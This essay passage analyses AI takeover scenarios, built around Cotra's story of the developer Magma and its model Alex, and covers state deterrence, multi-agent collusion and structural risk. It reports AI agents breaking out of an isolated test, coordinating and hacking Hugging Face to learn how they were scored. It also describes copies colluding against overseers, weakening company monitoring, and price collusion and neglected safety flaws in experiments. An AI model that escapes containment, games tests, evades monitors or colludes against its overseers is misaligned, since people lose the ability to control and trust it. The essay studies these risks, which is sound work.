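These ratings are the team's own judgements, and it openly favours a halt, so the first row is unsurprising. Its view of Light-Touch is more relevant here, because Magma operates in roughly that world. The team expects governments to step in once AI affects national security, and writes that "it is difficult to tell stories where the government does not become more involved". Cotra can leave the government out partly because her story moves so fast. If takeoff lasted several years, she would need to explain why the government did nothing.

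Government involvement might also recreate the single developer. If the US merged its leading AI companies into a national project, several close competitors would become one organisation with a much longer lead and military backing. The project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep its models away from terrorists. But it would still have to align its AI, and if it failed as Magma does, Cotra's scenario could play out with few changes.

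### Threats of sabotage

Other countries might sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence, similar to nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. Each state expects this and therefore holds back. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

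*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is less confident. The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing and disrupt it before those rivals gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a government needs two months to notice a dangerous project and another month to disable it. It could stop a project that would take a year to become unstoppable, but not one that would take ten weeks. A fast takeoff could therefore make deterrence fail.

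Security must also be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and interfere with it. At the time, the team thought visibility and the potential for sabotage were probably both high, because training a leading model took many thousands of advanced chips. That could change if developers needed fewer chips or hid them better.

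Deterrence also depends on states agreeing about what they are deterring. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance camp believes that whoever first builds superintelligence can control it and use it to overpower everyone else. The extinction camp also expects superintelligence soon, but predicts that people will lose control of it. The replacement camp expects AI to take over many jobs without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Many experts hedge between these views, and governments presumably do too.

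Each doctrine implies a different role for the state. A government that believes in dominance has reason to race and to attack anyone who gets ahead. One that fears extinction has reason to stop everybody, itself included. One that expects only replacement will treat AI as an ordinary industry and try to stay competitive. Amadori and colleagues worry that one country might see a huge new data centre as a bid for world domination while its owner sees it as a normal investment. The owner may not realise that building it could provoke an attack, and would then regard any sabotage as unprovoked.

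Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles. So two states could each believe they would win a war, especially if one had secretly compromised the other's networks. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's missile submarines and so destroy its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would stop even a superintelligence from doing this. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

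Former officials now discuss such attacks openly. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, who once worked in the White House, considers what the US should do if China is the first to develop artificial general intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options range from infiltration and cyberattacks to missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous choice. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It called the idea an extreme form of American attempts to contain Chinese technology, the kind of clash in interpretation that Amadori and colleagues had in mind.

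It is hard to say whether sabotage would make an AI takeover less likely. An attack might destroy Alex before its copies were ready to act. But if Magma's government expected an attack, it might hide the project and rush it, leaving less time for safety tests and fewer outsiders who could spot a problem.

### What governments did in 2026

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project in 2026, but several tried to influence who could build advanced AI and how. For example, Chinese companies that couldn't import chips could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides them with more than a set amount, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence,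 according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule slows Chinese developers, but its purpose is to keep the US ahead, so it could give American companies something closer to Magma's comfortable lead over foreign rivals. It doesn't make them use that lead to improve safety, and their closest competitors are mostly each other. China may also see the rule as a reason to speed up its own chip industry. Even within the US government, officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule, which a story that treats the government as a single character would miss. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department, which issued the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

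President Donald Trump's AI task force more clearly serves to speed up AI development. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", using the administration's new name for AI. Its job is to keep America in the lead, and it has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Clayton's argument that "the risk of not being first is high", quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, is close to the dominance doctrine. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders the US opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he also said it needed watching.

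The same administration has also arranged voluntary oversight of AI companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety concerns around the start of October. On 3 December, task force officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. This resembles the weakest version of Karnofsky's agency, which monitors companies only with their permission, except that here the companies also hire the auditor.

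The US and China have made some attempt to avoid conflict. In September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent also said this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The agreement would do little to prevent Critch's flash war if the humans had standing orders to retaliate.

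California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking a legally binding order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem found at every major AI laboratory (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

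This is probably the closest real parallel to Magma catching Alex and publishing the evidence. A government responded, but it took almost four months to sue, and OpenAI released a new flagship model in the same month. The case also targets only OpenAI, so rivals could gain if a court slowed it down. Still, California sued despite having a lot to lose. The state attracted about 90% of American venture capital in 2026, and half of the AI funding behind that figure was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the Production Web, governments with that much at stake tend to loosen their rules, so the lawsuit is some evidence that Critch's story is too bleak about them.

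Britain has made the broadest proposal for restraining AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: AI that people can control and correct, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for the public good. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

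The institute has some of the expertise that Karnofsky imagined for IAIA, but Burnham is asking AI companies to cooperate with it and cannot order other countries to do so. Its American equivalent has about an eighth of its budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US and China would also have to approve the compact. In early December, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, said Britain hoped for something like a "coalition of the willing". It said Burnham would probably avoid major moves when he took over the G20 presidency in Miami later that month, and would begin with private talks. Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact in November 2027, but has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act. If events moved as fast as they do in Cotra's story, Magma could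 deploy Alex and lose control of it between the Miami summit and the signing.

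## Many AI systems: would they check each other or act together?

If governments are too slow to stop a system like Alex, other AI systems might be fast enough. They could check its work as quickly as it produced it and defend a network at any hour. But they would have to side with people, and in Cotra's story none of them does. Magma runs at least hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex, and none of them warns anyone about the coup.

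### Why the copies of Alex stick together

Cotra spends little time on this step. The copies have the same training and would all gain by escaping human control, so she assumes they will rebel together.

Some readers expect moral scruples to stop most AI copies from joining a takeover, since few humans are psychopaths. Cotra replies that humans under the near-total control of a group with different values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to revolt.

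Shared training would help the copies coordinate. If Alex's motives come from that training, every copy starts with the same motives. Each can then guess what the others will do by asking what it would do itself, so they may hardly need to negotiate.

But copies with the same motives can still have conflicting goals, since each may want a high score for its own work. A copy might then get a safer reward by exposing a plot than by joining one. Copies' motives can also diverge when some get further training for particular jobs. And a coup with a million participants would take a lot of communication on Magma's computers.

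The chance that a plot gets reported can depend heavily on whether copies of an AI system decide alike. Suppose 100 copies learn of a plot, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 95%. Real copies would probably fall in between, since they work on different tasks and their output is partly random.

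In a footnote, Cotra mentions a family of training methods Magma could try, which reward copies of Alex for pointing out each other's lies and manipulation. She thinks these methods are important but all need significant caution. For example, a copy might learn to raise false alarms, or two copies might find that they both score well by not reporting each other.

### Supervisors and collusion

Cotra concedes that other models almost as intelligent as Alex might supervise it better than people could. One of them might notice, for example, that Alex's efficient supply chain would collapse in a shortage, and Alex would then not be rewarded for hiding the problem. But Magma has to trust the supervisor, and a supervisor trained in the same way as Alex might be playing the training game too.

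In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky hopes that people could use AI systems to check each other, even without a trustworthy supervisor. He compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates, but might get them to evaluate and criticise each other. In the AI version, which Karnofsky calls "checks and balances", some systems would critique, supervise or even rewrite others. The right arrangement might protect human interests even if no system in it would be safe alone. However, it could fail if the systems collude, just as the candidates could agree to praise each other and split the company.

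Drexler thinks people can prevent such a deal. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argued against the common view that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. Drexler says this argument doesn't require any limit on intelligence. People sometimes confuse it with his older proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, and object that the services would be too limited to matter.

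He proposes "open agencies", in which AI systems play different roles and people guide the whole. For example, some systems might propose designs for a vaccine factory, others might look for flaws, and people would choose between the surviving designs. To collude, a designer and a critic would have to recognise each other as partners, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them. People could make each step harder by cutting off private communication, erasing the systems' memories between tasks, slipping in designs with known flaws, and rewarding any critic that finds the flaws.

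Earlier that year, Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of scheme in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and thought the natural outcome was for them to cooperate with each other but not with humans. They might be able to verify each other's promises by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably. He also argued that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent, even if people thought they were playing the agents off against each other.

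Pluralists reply that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Today's AI systems can't merge into one agent, and even systems that understood each other perfectly would have to communicate and synchronise their work. If they get better at this gradually, people should see power becoming concentrated and have time to respond. Pluralists also expect people to hand over control when AI systems are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. Humanity's smarter descendants would then have to deal with the problem of perfect coordination.

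This is reassuring only if people notice the change and can afford to reverse it. Secret coordination is hard to notice, and a company that separated its AI systems to prevent it might lose business to one that let them work together. But Yudkowsky's argument is about *sufficiently* intelligent systems, and weaker ones could be useful long before that point. Drexler's safeguards seem most promising while people can still tell whether a communication channel is closed. They might then last long enough for AI to help solve alignment, even if they would eventually fail.

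### A balance of power that leaves people out

Even if AI systems do check each other, people may not benefit. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Joe Carlsmith argued about this in 2021, when Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) describes society as a collection of badly behaved agents that competition keeps in check. For example, Amazon is very powerful and isn't well aligned with human goals in general, yet society more or less manages to direct it towards them. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military, and other countries hold it back. Aschenbrenner expected competition to keep AI systems in check too, unless one suddenly became far more capable than everything else.

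Carlsmith replied that no single human has taken over the world, and human institutions constantly compete with each other, yet chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them. He also imagined a world dominated by several powerful AI systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. The systems hold each other in check, so none of them wins, but people are too weak to compete with any of them and the future is still devoted to getting clicks.

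So for Carlsmith the important question was whether *people* would stay competitive. He thought they might do so by building aligned AI as strong as the misaligned kind, or by relying on other advantages, such as existing armies, control over computing power and narrower AI tools. He thought the second approach would probably work only temporarily, if at all, because the misaligned systems would keep improving.

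Aschenbrenner doubted that many different systems would all fail in the same way and deceive everyone together. American and Chinese military AI, for instance, would have instructions to fight each other, and it would take an extreme failure for them to collaborate instead. Carlsmith answered by separating three things that a takeover story can easily run together:

- Many systems might be misaligned at once, simply because nobody had worked out how to align them.
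- Many might deceive people at once, each for its own reasons.
- They might actively collaborate, on deception or anything else.

Carlsmith found the first very plausible, and expected a lot of deception if it happened. He thought active collaboration was possible, but his argument didn't depend on it. He was also less confident than Aschenbrenner that people could get one misaligned system to fight another. People would want their own system to win, so they would be tempted to give it more resources and independence, which would help it if it turned on them.

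He took some comfort in the prospect of many AI systems. If takeoff was slow, he expected people to trade and bargain in complicated ways with misaligned AIs that were not yet overwhelmingly powerful, and he expected no single "AI bloc" to unite against humanity. One system might also expose another's deception if people could give it a good enough reason.

According to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book, a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds with a similar worry, that AIs might cooperate voluntarily with each other while treating humans as an unchecked government would. Critch's flash economy scenario ends much like this, with three DAOs keeping the peace among themselves on a planet where people can no longer live.

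Constitutional checks help ordinary citizens partly because competing politicians need their votes, taxes and labour. AI systems that ran their own factories might need none of these. The pluralists' hope that AIs will trade and obey the law has the same weakness. Laws inherited from human institutions might protect people's property for a long time, but only if the AIs kept finding those laws useful after people could no longer enforce them.

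### Factions and bargains

There are several possible outcomes between all AIs acting together and all of them trading within the law. If a few companies each train one flagship model, the AIs might most naturally split into factions by model, with all copies of a model on the same side. Kokotajlo assumes this when he counts about ten minds. The factions might make deals like treaties between countries, and these deals wouldn't automatically include people. If developers gave different copies different values, there could be many smaller factions, and some might want human allies.

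People might last longer in such a world than in Cotra's. For a while, they could do enough damage to deter attacks, but this protection would fade as AI became more powerful. Weaker AI factions might also defend human rights because they feared losing their own next. That protection would fail if the AIs found it easy to treat human rights separately from their own.

European colonisation is a gloomy precedent. Some local rulers who were losing a war invited a European power to help them, and their enemies then turned to another European power to keep up. The rivalry between the Europeans drew them further in. Similarly, two countries might each give more control to AI they didn't fully trust because the other was doing the same.

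A more hopeful possibility is an amnesty, in which a company or government could promise a misaligned AI some of what it wants, such as its own computers, if it admits to being misaligned. An AI that expected to rule the world would turn this down, but one that expected years of supervision followed by a small share in somebody else's victory might accept. Researchers could then look for the mistake in its training and recall similar models. But the AI would have to believe that people would keep their promise, and at present it would have no legal way to enforce it.

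### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 incident over which California sued OpenAI, many copies of one model acted together when they had the opportunity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra and another staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated with Redwood Research's chief scientist.

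*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they wanted a general way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and much less to steal answers.

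About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents then in contact with each other quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would be useful to the others. This is evidence against the idea that each copy would look after only its own score. Cotra writes in her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that agents didn't free ride and were often eager to take on part of a larger project. She had expected a few separate escapes, or perhaps one agent with several helpers.

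The 90% figure is not a reliable guide to AI agents in general. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those launched, and an impossible task gives an agent an unusual reason to cheat. The agents also had similar goals, so they had little reason to fight. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour. Their coordination was far from perfect and sometimes broke down into conflict. Both models came from OpenAI, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a rival's model would have joined or reported them.

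Cotra still feels that the incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. This is her judgement of how far the agents' behaviour had moved, and she gives no formula for it. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. The group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and the company might meanwhile give it more and more work. In this version, the AI takes over its developer first, and many copies over several generations do what Alex's copies do in one generation.

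The investigation was also a small trial of AI supervision, in which the AI was useful but not reliable. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They said they couldn't have understood the incident nearly as quickly without it. But Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and it made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They found no case of Sol lying to them, but couldn't rule it out because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

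### Teams in which nobody checks

AI systems can also fail to check each other even when they aren't conspiring. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model and had the same goals. It tested five Anthropic models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model on two programming tasks.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide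 how much safety to give up.

The single agent wrote the whole program alone. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't talk to each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

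The other task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, even though misinformation attracted the most views. Here Mythos Preview had the *smallest* gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore couldn't use a model's general ability, or its results on a different task, to predict how safe a team would be.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous mistakes. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. If these behaviours explain the gap, teams and single agents that behaved alike should get similar results. The table shows how many more sepsis cases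 each arrangement caught than the basic team, before and after statistically adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted repairs.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team (percentage points) | Gain left after the adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

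The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it seems to have helped in another way, by making the agents more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy. It also worked fairly well on the news task, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

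In one result that bears directly on Karnofsky's hope, agents with no reason to collude still checked each other's work poorly. The researchers tried using separate reviewers, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

Appointing a safety lead works if the lead is aligned. If the lead were a model like Alex, the appointment would give a possibly deceptive agent authority over all the others, so a measure meant to reduce carelessness could make sabotage easier. The experiment didn't test this, because every agent was supposed to cooperate. It also couldn't test how agents treat a rival developer's model, because each team ran on a single Claude model.

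### Mixing models from different developers

Economists have started to run experiments with groups of models from different developers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four AI sellers in a simulated market, using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee told each seller to maximise its long-run profit. The sellers could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or explained how demand worked. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds.

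Every product cost 1.00 to make. If each seller simply did the best it could against the others, the price would be about 1.33 and each would earn 0.08 per round. If they acted as a single monopoly, the price would be 2.05 and each would earn 0.20. But a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so each had a strong temptation to undercut the group. Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

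collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Four copies of Claude captured 79% of it, four of Gemini captured 72%, and four of DeepSeek's model captured 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none of it, but customers didn't benefit, because GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly level.

Mixing the models made no significant difference on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with high prices and the others stayed just below them. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. So adding a rival developer's model can weaken or strengthen collusion, depending on how the models behave.

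Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of sellers ran on models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the sellers not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but enforcing the rule from outside did. These results fit Drexler's emphasis on how people arrange the systems and count against relying on variety alone. Lee also cites some evidence for factions. In a 2025 study by Papachristou and Yuan, language models that were forming networks tended to link to models like themselves.

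Keeping prices high is much easier than planning a coup. A seller only has to watch the last few prices, and it can abandon the arrangement at any time with little risk. The experiments also used small models with their reasoning turned down or off. Still, the results show that AI systems from competing companies can act together at other people's expense without communicating, so cutting off communication may not be enough to stop them.

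Training may do more to prevent collusion. *PROVE* (2026) tests ten models, as released by their developers, for collusion over long tasks. They colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, which was best at the tasks, colluded in 82%, so choosing a more capable model did not prevent collusion. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, not to collude. After fewer than 200 training interactions, it colluded in 1% of episodes and did its tasks as well as before.

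That is a large improvement for very little training, and it suggests that capable systems don't inevitably collude when put together. But the researchers trained and tested the model in the same environment. As with Magma's tests of Alex, a model that had learned to hide its collusion would score well, and so would one that had stopped colluding.

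## Gradual structural failure: could competition ruin a world of obedient AI systems?

Suppose training could stop AI systems from colluding, deceiving people or seizing power, so that every company, government and household had AI that did what it was told. The deepest disagreement about single-developer stories is whether competition would still be dangerous in that world. If obedient AI makes competition survivable, Cotra's story of one company, Magma, failing to align one model, Alex, contains the central problem, and rivals matter mainly because they make Magma hurry. If it doesn't, people might lose control of the future even if Magma aligned Alex perfectly.

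### Risks without a culprit

Analysts often sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody intends harm, and accidents, where a system fails. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that some dangers are neither. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, for example, even if nobody misused it and every system worked as designed. They proposed looking at how a technology changes the situation people are in, including whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition look winner-take-all. Dangers that arise this way, such as the one in Critch's flash war, are structural risks.

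*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* links this idea to Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes. It also points out that the category has vague boundaries if it means risks with especially important structural causes. In Cotra's story, for instance, Magma's haste has a structural cause, but the catastrophe still requires a misaligned AI. A clearer test is whether a story's catastrophe would still happen without the misalignment.

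### The automated chief executive

In 2021, readers applied this test to the Production Web in the comments under Critch's post. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the companies in the story failed simply because their AI was not aligned with its owners. Critch asked her to point to a specific decision in the story that showed this.

In reply, Christiano asked why a company would try to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade at machine speed and grow about as fast as anyone else. He asked at what point it would start using its resources against its owners, and why its AI wouldn't explain to the board what was coming. He added that humans already compete and trade with each other. Competition makes them produce and save a great deal, but they still choose what to do with the proceeds.

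Another commenter pointed out that companies already pursue goals slightly different from their shareholders' interests. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company in which they own shares. An AI that faithfully served the company could harm shareholders in the same ways.

Critch answered with a more detailed story about an automated chief executive. At first the AI meets the board regularly, and the board corrects any decisions it dislikes. These meetings are slow and the company begins to lose ground to its competitors, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every other board does the same, and each wishes the others would stop. They can't agree to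 slow down, and competition law might forbid such an agreement. Critch calls this a bargaining failure between the boards. Each AI follows its instructions, but the companies move further from what anyone wanted.

Christiano considered this AI a textbook case of misalignment because it keeps people happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want. He compared it to someone who takes your property and will return it only if you check on them every day. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of AI, one that behaves well only when people can check, while understanding that its other actions will kill them.

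This is a strong reply to the Production Web, where people die and the companies keep operating. It is weaker against the automated chief executive, which warns the board and then obeys it. An AI that does what its user intends is aligned in the ordinary sense, even if the user is making a terrible mistake. Much therefore depends on what the AI knows, what it tells the board, and whether the board can still change its mind.

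The answer also depends on how hard the check-ins are. One commenter suggested that if a single team could do them in a couple of days, the AI must have been only slightly misaligned, and competition made the board give up an easy safeguard, but that if they needed a large fraction of the effort used to train the AI, it was badly misaligned from the start. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, whereas Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for business. In Christiano's story, society makes repeated repairs and relies on constant checking until the checks fail.

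### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought part of the dispute was about words. He accused Christiano of treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, and preferred to treat it as a quantity that could rise or fall. He warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1. However many times you multiply 1 by itself, you still get 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

which is practically zero.

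Suppose an automated economy makes a million important decisions, and each has a 99.99% chance of doing no fatal harm. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of survival only if the decisions fail independently and a single failure is enough to ruin everything. If one hidden flaw caused all the failures, the chance of no failures could be as high as 99.99%, but if the flaw did cause a failure, all the decisions would fail together.

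The number could also stand for the fraction of human values that survives each decision. The calculation then assumes that every decision loses the same fraction of what is left and that nobody ever restores any of it. If people instead restore 1% of whatever is missing after each decision, the economy settles at about 99% alignment, however many decisions it makes. If they restore only 0.0001%, it settles at about 1%. The effect of a small flaw therefore depends heavily on how much people keep correcting the losses, which Critch's boards stop doing.

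Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the AI systems in the Production Web would score very low, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care.

Critch also expected companies to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage over their competitors. Keeping people alive in a world full of such systems might require a much higher standard. His prediction is plausible, but it makes his argument partly about imperfect alignment, which Christiano also fears.

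### The cost of keeping human values

If caring about people is expensive, companies that do it will lose to companies that don't. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He imagined a world in which the average investor saves 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%, spending the rest on things they value. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. A simple calculation gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the person's wealth grows by a factor of

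10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so their share falls by about 31%. Taxes also usually move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

Critch agreed that the long-run burden was tiny. He worried about the early part of a takeoff with several powerful groups, when companies that want only power might quickly overtake the rest. He imagined two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a more ruthless business subculture develops, too gradually to alarm either country's leaders. It makes the first country richer and begins to threaten the second. By then the first country's leaders are too weak to suppress it, and the second country lets a similar subculture grow so that it can keep up. The AI systems obey their owners, but the owners don't care enough about keeping humanity alive.

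Christiano asked why the ruthless subculture would get ahead, since people with kinder aims can also invest for the future. Critch thought that anyone who wanted influence would find it easiest to invest in the ruthless companies or copy them. He also thought these companies might cooperate unusually well because they shared a simple goal. Christiano doubted that they would. An American manufacturer that gave its best techniques to a Chinese competitor would lose business, so competition should select against such generosity.

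Critch answered that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. He feared that the parts of each company best at such deals would be fast and simple, and would care less about human life. But a company aligned with its shareholders could presumably bargain just as fast. Critch never showed why indifference to people would bring a large advantage, and this is probably the biggest gap in his argument.

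Carl Shulman thought governments would step in well before extinction. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Such powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for much less serious reasons. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that continued competition was going to kill them. Only a few governments would have to agree, and they could give up some efficiency while staying ahead of everyone else. Shulman made an exception for AI that let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

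A variation on the flash war is perhaps the best counterexample. Leaders hand military decisions to AI that is mostly aligned but bad at bargaining with enemies. It sincerely recommends automatic threats, the leaders agree, and the resulting war moves too fast for them to stop. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to run a war should be able to forecast this danger, and he doubted that leaders would give such incompetent systems complete and irreversible control. Leaders might do so if the AI had outperformed them at almost everything else. An AI system's ability can vary between tasks, as it did for OpenAI's agents across different research tasks.

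Kosoy suggested that people could ask aligned AI to solve the cooperation problem. Even AI not designed to cooperate could help design AI that would. It would also have reason to change itself to cooperate if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy wanted more research on this, but found it plausible that solving ordinary alignment would be enough. This works only if people ask for help while they can still act on the answer. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI, which is where Cotra's racing assumption applies.

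### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) broadened the structural argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI capability never jumps suddenly and no AI plots to seize power. They also use "alignment" to describe how well an economy or a state, as well as an AI system, satisfies what people want.

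Their main idea is that societies serve people partly because they need people. Consumers and voters influence companies and governments through deliberate choices, but companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. If AI can do all the work, the pressure to look after people weakens, even if every institution keeps functioning.

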